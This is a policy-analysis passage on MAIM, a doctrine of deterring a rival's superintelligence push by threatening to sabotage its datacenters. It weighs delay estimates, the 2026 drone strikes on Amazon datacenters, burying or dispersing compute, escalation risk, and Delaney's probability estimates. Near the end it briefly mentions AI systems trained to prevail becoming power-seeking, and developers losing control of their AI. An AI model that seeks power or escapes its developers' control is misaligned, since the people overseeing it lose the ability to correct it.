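In August, officials and experts gave a similar assessment in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), saying the strikes had significantly slowed the program but not eliminated it. Iran probably still had most of its highly enriched uranium, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further, and US intelligence reportedly believed Iranians could still reach the stock buried at Isfahan. Iran was also keeping international inspectors out of its most sensitive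 sites, so the attackers could not be sure what they had destroyed.

The length of a delay depends on what counts as finishing the project. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that, before the 2025 strikes, American analysts thought Iran needed at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon, whereas Israel's Mossad thought it could make a crude device in 15 days. A government estimating how long a maiming attack had delayed a rival would face the same problem, and superintelligence is much harder to define than a bomb.

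The Iran analogy does help MAIM in one respect, because it suggests that an attacker that keeps watching and can strike again may turn a six-month delay into a much longer one. The estimates are of how long Iran would need if it tried to build a bomb, and more than a year after the first strikes it still didn't have one. The US could do this to Iran and was willing to accept the consequences. It is less clear that it could do the same to China, which can retaliate far more forcefully.

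An AI project would also recover from an attack more easily than Iran's nuclear program. Iran's uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks that have to be dug out of the ground, whereas a developer can store copies of its model weights wherever it likes before an attack. AI research can also speed up further AI research, while enriching uranium doesn't speed up later enrichment. Suppose an attack halts a project in which AI is improving AI at ten times the ordinary pace of research. If the project is stopped for six months while a rival continues at the ordinary pace, it can make up for the rival's progress in less than three weeks after restarting at full speed. The attack changes the outcome only if the rival uses those six months for more than ordinary research, such as starting its own recursion or reaching a settlement.

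### How many targets there are

Mazarr objects that neither the US nor China could carry out the threat, because neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Whether an attacker needs to hit hundreds of sites depends on what it is trying to stop. Frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that most AI compute is in large datacenters, so stopping a single training run might mean hitting only a few sites. But if the developer can resume the run elsewhere, the attacker also has to hit the sites it might move to, and Mazarr's figure of hundreds becomes more plausible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also considers the possibility that the dangerous step is only a small amount of further training on an existing model, which other states could have great difficulty foreseeing or preventing.

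Hendrycks and colleagues made their claim about concentration in early 2025, and neither they nor Mazarr says how many sites matter. Construction since then has helped both arguments. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), and its datacenter investments in Louisiana this year total about $18 billion. Campuses of that size are conspicuous targets, but each new one also gives a damaged project another place to move.

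The best evidence of what a physical attack does to a datacenter also comes from Amazon. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of its datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby. Fortune (2026) reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from fighting the fires. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) noted that Amazon already expected a "prolonged" recovery. At the end of April, two months after the strikes, Amazon was warning customers that recovery would take several more months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

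In mid-September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Cruise missiles had also struck its Bahrain site, and that region was effectively offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon had no date for reopening.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck Amazon because it supported the US military, so these were not maiming attacks. But they do show that Hendrycks and colleagues were right about how fragile datacenters are. Drones put some of them out of action for more than six months, without the need for hypersonic missiles. Cloud companies spread their datacenters across zones that can back each other up. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this arrangement failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

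The critics can point out that, although the buildings were lost for months, Amazon said most of the customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

A frontier developer would find it harder than an ordinary business to move its computing elsewhere. AI computing capacity is scarce, according to Justin Copie, the head of an Amazon partner company quoted by Haranas, and few places would have thousands of suitable chips idle. But a government could order other companies to give up their chips, and probably would if it thought its survival was at stake.

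Supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block supplies for months or years. Doing so would make a strike more effective, because the victim could not easily replace the hardware it lost. Without a strike, blocking supplies would do much less, since a recursion lasting a few months would run mostly on chips the developer already had.

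### Burying and dispersing datacenters

A state that expects attacks could prepare by building its datacenter deep underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, argue that this would be ruinous. They estimate that construction could take three to five times as long as for a standard datacenter, adding several years, and that the project's total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. The datacenter would also be hard to cool, and prohibitively difficult to enlarge if the developer later needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

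The cost of burying datacenters looks less prohibitive now that one company plans to spend $220 billion in a year, but time is a bigger obstacle. A state that starts digging when a recursion seems close will probably finish too late, so burial is an option mainly for states that start years ahead. The drone strikes may have persuaded some states to start. Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is considering underground datacenters.

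Dispersing AI facilities may be quicker than burying them. Mazarr recommends dispersal along with active defenses and spare capacity. Wildeford and Delaney think that distributed computing and decentralized training are already making AI development less dependent on particular facilities. If they are right, a state could gain some protection by using many sites instead of a few.

As Hendrycks and Khoja say, all of this takes money and effort away from research. The resulting delay may be the most reliable one that MAIM can offer, because it begins before any attack and doesn't require anyone to notice a recursion in time. However, the threat slows a racer most at the beginning, and each year of hardening makes an actual attack less likely to work.

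## Whether escalation could be managed

A maiming attack on a great power could start a war whether or not it stopped the AI project. Rehman and two colleagues, in a March 2025 RAND commentary, consider this MAIM's worst fault. Each government would be threatening to start a war over a condition that neither could identify with confidence. The commentary warns that the two sides would study each other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr, one of the three, quotes this warning in his later essay.

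Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which he finds somewhat reassuring. Kreps, writing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that a long and ambiguous approach also raises the risk of miscalculation.

As the RAND commentary also objected, the threat of sabotage alone gives the leading state no reason to stop if it loses its program either way. Stopping ends the program for certain, while continuing ends it only if an attack comes and works. The added risk of a wider war might persuade the state to stop, but that is the danger MAIM is supposed to contain. Stopping is still somewhat better than being sabotaged, because a state that halts a recursion keeps its datacenters, can go on selling ordinary AI services, and may get its rival to halt as well. Better terms for stopping would make the threat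 less dependent on the risk of war.

The country leading in AI can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as evidence that a vague red line can protect a power grid. But if the threat protects the grid, it may also protect datacenters, which MAIM needs to stay vulnerable. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article called such threats "effective hardening" and thought them plausible but destabilizing.

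In a late 2025 review, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles don't seem to allow a strike that the US would know was non-nuclear. A conventional missile attack on an American datacenter could look like the start of a nuclear war until the warhead landed.

### When a state would strike

Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that a frightened government with incomplete information can either wait to learn more or attack and accept retaliation as the lesser evil.

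A government might strike on little suspicion. Suppose it thinks domination would be 20 times as bad as the consequences of striking first. If the probability of a breakout is *p*, waiting has an expected harm of 20*p* and striking has a harm of 1, so striking looks better once *p* exceeds 1/20, or 5%. In the earlier false-alarm example, about 32% of flagged projects were real breakouts, so this government would attack every flagged project, including the two-thirds that were harmless.

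The 5% threshold assumes that strikes always work and that the government must strike now or lose the chance. If only half of strikes work, the threshold doubles to 10%. If likely retaliation makes striking five times as harmful to the government, the threshold rises from 5% to 25%. A government that could wait a month and still strike successfully would usually do better to wait. The danger is greatest when it thinks it is about to lose its chance, because the rival is close to superintelligence or has nearly finished moving its chips underground.

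Some of MAIM's safety measures, such as remote datacenters and mild forms of sabotage, reduce the harm an attack would do, but this also lowers the threshold for attacking. The tradeoff is worthwhile only if mild attacks do not escalate. Ten cyberattacks that each carried an independent 2% risk of war would together carry about an 18% risk, more than a single missile strike with a 10% risk.

Arnold also fears a preemptive spiral. Each side expects its rival to attack if it suspects a breakout, believes it would lose if that happened, and concludes that it must attack first, knowing that the other is reasoning the same way. This is a familiar account of how surprise attacks happen, but it fits MAIM imperfectly, because bombing a rival's datacenters does not destroy the missiles and hackers that threaten your own. To prevent the attack, a state would have to strike those forces and so start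 the larger war itself. The spiral would be more realistic if AI systems carried out most cyberattacks, since destroying the datacenters would then partly disarm the rival.

### Dangers of MAIM and dangers of the race

Hendrycks and Khoja answer most of these complaints as they answer the one about poor visibility, by blaming the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. Even if nobody had proposed MAIM, Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. In their view, MAIM adds milder options and gives frightened governments a way to explain what they fear.

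MAIM should be compared with an AI race rather than with peace, which may not be possible. But a doctrine of sabotage adds dangers to that race. It requires states to prepare attacks, commit to using them, and leave their own projects exposed to attack. These steps make attacking easier or holding back more embarrassing.

*Against racing to AGI* supports MAIM only in part. It argues that racing is in nobody's interest and that deterrence, even if temporary, could slow the most advanced projects and leave more time for safety research. However, it favors cooperation, and it reaches no conclusion on whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. It adds that rivals under a deterrence regime might train their AI systems to prevail over an adversary, making those systems more inclined to seek power.

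Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the RAND commentary's description of threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They reply that those words describe the bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging it is self-defense. They expect norms to shift as officials grasp the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. The self-defense argument has some moral force, but escalation depends on how the victim sees the attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now treat training an AI as normal and firing missiles at datacenters as unacceptable. An American president whose country had just lost several datacenters would probably not accept that the US was the aggressor because it had trained a model.

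The best reply is that the escalation ladder lets a state show growing resolve in steps, while its rival can still back down. Delaney likewise expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage. A commenter under his review adds that sabotage could be an outlet for retaliation. American hawks who wanted a wider war would have to win over colleagues who preferred to intensify existing cyber operations, which are quieter and cause less trouble abroad.

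Starting with milder steps, such as cyberattacks, works only while those steps still do enough damage. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that they will, because a frontier project could use large numbers of AIs to fix its security flaws, and because even states at war have carried out few cyberattacks that did severe, targeted damage. The paper imagines a government that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular datacenter, perhaps because the rival has begun hiding its work. If only missiles can reach the site, the government must either fire them or fail to carry out its threat.

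The paper also raises a concern from nuclear security, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. MAIM requires the important decision-makers on both sides to believe in it already, and one who doesn't may continue a project that the other side considers an obvious provocation.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardened its project and kept racing, others could "justifiably consider sober next steps". But by then the milder attacks would have failed, and most of the remaining steps would be violent.

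### Whether to make the threats public

The TIME op-ed proposed that Washington state openly how it would treat destabilizing projects. A rival that knows what will provoke an attack is less likely to provoke one by accident. But countries don't always believe each other's warnings. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, so the US might mistake a serious one for a bluff.

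Leaders can make a public threat more credible by staking their reputations on it, but this also makes the threat harder to abandon. Suppose Beijing promises to sabotage any American attempt at recursive AI self-improvement, and Washington promises massive retaliation for any such sabotage. Both would find it harder to back down, and the threats would not help either government see what the other's labs are doing.

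Public threats also make it harder for the target to give in. Wildeford and Delaney expect American politicians to portray a settlement as submission to blackmail. Delaney notes that the US could avoid this by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety worries, but that would be less believable if China had just issued an ultimatum on television. The US could give that explanation more credibly after a private warning. Threats also don't always need to be explicit. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian jet must do before an ally shoots it down, and Delaney thinks Russia would be bolder if it knew its incursions would go unpunished. Private warnings therefore look safer than public ones, at least until the two sides have agreed on what they are warning each other about.

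### Delaney's 25%

Delaney has put numbers on the whole sequence, with the US as the leader and China as the attacker:

1. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the US alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power.
2. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
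3. If it does so, he gives a 60% chance that the US will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same inputs imply a 42% chance of an effective Chinese attack, and a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the US does not back down. That 17% includes war, the outcome feared in the RAND paper, but also the possibility that the US carries on training at protected sites without a war. The table changes one input at a time.

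| Change to Delaney's inputs | China attacks, US yields | China attacks, US does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 17% |
| China expects disempowerment: 90% | 32% | 22% |
| China expects disempowerment: 30% | 11% | 7% |
| China attacks effectively: 90% | 38% | 25% |
| China attacks effectively: 30% | 13% | 8% |
| US yields: 90% | 38% | 4% |
| US yields: 30% | 13% | 29% |

If China becomes more fearful or more willing to attack, the US is more likely to yield, but a clash is also more likely. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should increase China's concern about superintelligence. By his own numbers, that would be risky unless the US also became more willing to settle.

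The result depends heavily on what counts as an attack. For low-level sabotage, the commenter who saw sabotage as an outlet put the three inputs at 90%, 95% and 70%, which gives about 60%. For extreme measures such as direct strikes, the commenter lowered the second input to 20% and reported about 17%, though the stated inputs multiply to about 13%. By these estimates, persistent hacking is far more likely than missile strikes, but the commenter expected hacking to delay superintelligence by a few years at most.

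Delaney treats the three premises as largely independent but admits that they interact. China may hold back if it expects the US to escalate. If the US expects China to attack and expects to back down itself, it may decide not to race, at least not visibly. That would be MAIM's greatest success, but the 25% estimate excludes it because the second premise holds only if attacks have delayed American AI. The estimate is better read as the chance that sabotage forces the US to yield. The chance that the threat alone restrains the US would be additional.

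### What the two governments seem to believe

Delaney's 70% relied on China's awareness growing as AI improved. In early 2026, Mazarr wrote that most reports of official Chinese thinking suggested otherwise. Chinese experts did not see a moment approaching when China would be at a profound disadvantage. They regarded the competition as gradual and thought that putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Another reader of Delaney's review also doubted the 70%, expecting confident technology executives to keep assuring party leaders that China was only slightly behind.

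Chinese state media do discuss the dangers of superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026) is a People's Daily commentator's interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The interview said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence, and that it was better to slow down a bit than risk an "irreversible and perilous situation". It also recommended promoting China's Global AI Governance Initiative worldwide.

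One interview is weak evidence of what China's leaders believe, and it barely changes the 70% figure. Delaney counts a takeover by a misaligned AI as disempowerment, so fear of superintelligence is relevant. But unlike fear of American domination, it gives Beijing a reason to slow its own labs as well as America's. Delaney thinks China would find it easier to reach a settlement with the US if it were willing to restrain itself. The interview may therefore support his third premise as much as his first, and it falls well short of a threat to sabotage anyone.

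Mazarr says that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. They might not stay calm after a shock. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants respond to an AI crisis under a simulated national security adviser. Participants who saw an advantage in reaching artificial general intelligence first urged a more aggressive response, bypassing the government's normal procedures. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader. The game probably overstates how readily real governments would start a war, because players risk nothing by starting one.

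### Sabotage as a prisoner's dilemma

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the US and China as players in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had defected. In this model, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

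The effect of repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish a defection later. A possible explanation is that after a decisive breakthrough, there would be no later round in which to punish the defection.

Root's model supports the forecast that states will sabotage each other, but it gives less support to MAIM as a policy. In the model, the two sides sabotage each other when cooperation fails, whereas under MAIM the threat of sabotage is supposed to make actual sabotage mostly unnecessary. When Root adds shared dangers to the model, such as misuse and misaligned AI, cooperation could become worthwhile.

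*Against racing to AGI* shows how such dangers can change the incentive to race. As proponents of racing see it, each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Only the ranking of these numbers matters. Under these payoffs, racing is always the better choice. The paper lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the dangers, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring domination. A state that expects its rival to hold back now gains nothing by racing, but one that expects its rival to race still prefers 1 to 0. Restraint therefore depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back too.

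### Protecting projects instead of threatening them

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, is meant to build that trust. The US would promise, as formal doctrine, not to preempt Chinese AI progress. It would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others, and would work with China on shared dangers such as AI-made biological weapons. It would also keep investing enough not to fall far behind. Mazarr admits that promises alone aren't enough, so he also calls for hardened infrastructure and an assured ability to retaliate against anyone who attacks it.

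Frelinger and Mueller propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy, in which the US would prepare to avoid disaster however the AI race went, rather than try to win or slow it. The US would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces.

Both plans would make a first strike less attractive in the earlier example. Retaliation makes striking worse for the attacker, and hardening makes a strike less likely to succeed. If a strike works only one time in four, the suspicion needed to justify it rises from 5% to 20%. Better defenses against AI-enabled forces would also make losing the race less terrible. If domination were 4 times as bad as striking first instead of 20, a government would need a 25% suspicion to justify a strike, even if strikes always worked.

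Hendrycks and Khoja think hardening would have the opposite effect, and warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. Both sides are partly right, because the effect depends on timing. Finished defenses discourage an attack, but while they are being built, a rival has reason to attack before it loses the chance. Hardening is therefore safest if both countries do it early, while neither believes a breakout is close. The acceleration of AI research in 2026 suggests this period may be ending.

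Mazarr's plan also has conflicting aims, because he wants the US to conceal parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China takes the same advice, each country will see less of the other's work and have more reason to fear it. The plan also depends on AI progress being gradual, as he expects. If a recursion gave one country a sudden lead, its rivals would face a well-protected project that they had promised not to attack. The same defenses would protect a project whose developers were losing control of their AI, even though their allies might want the project stopped.
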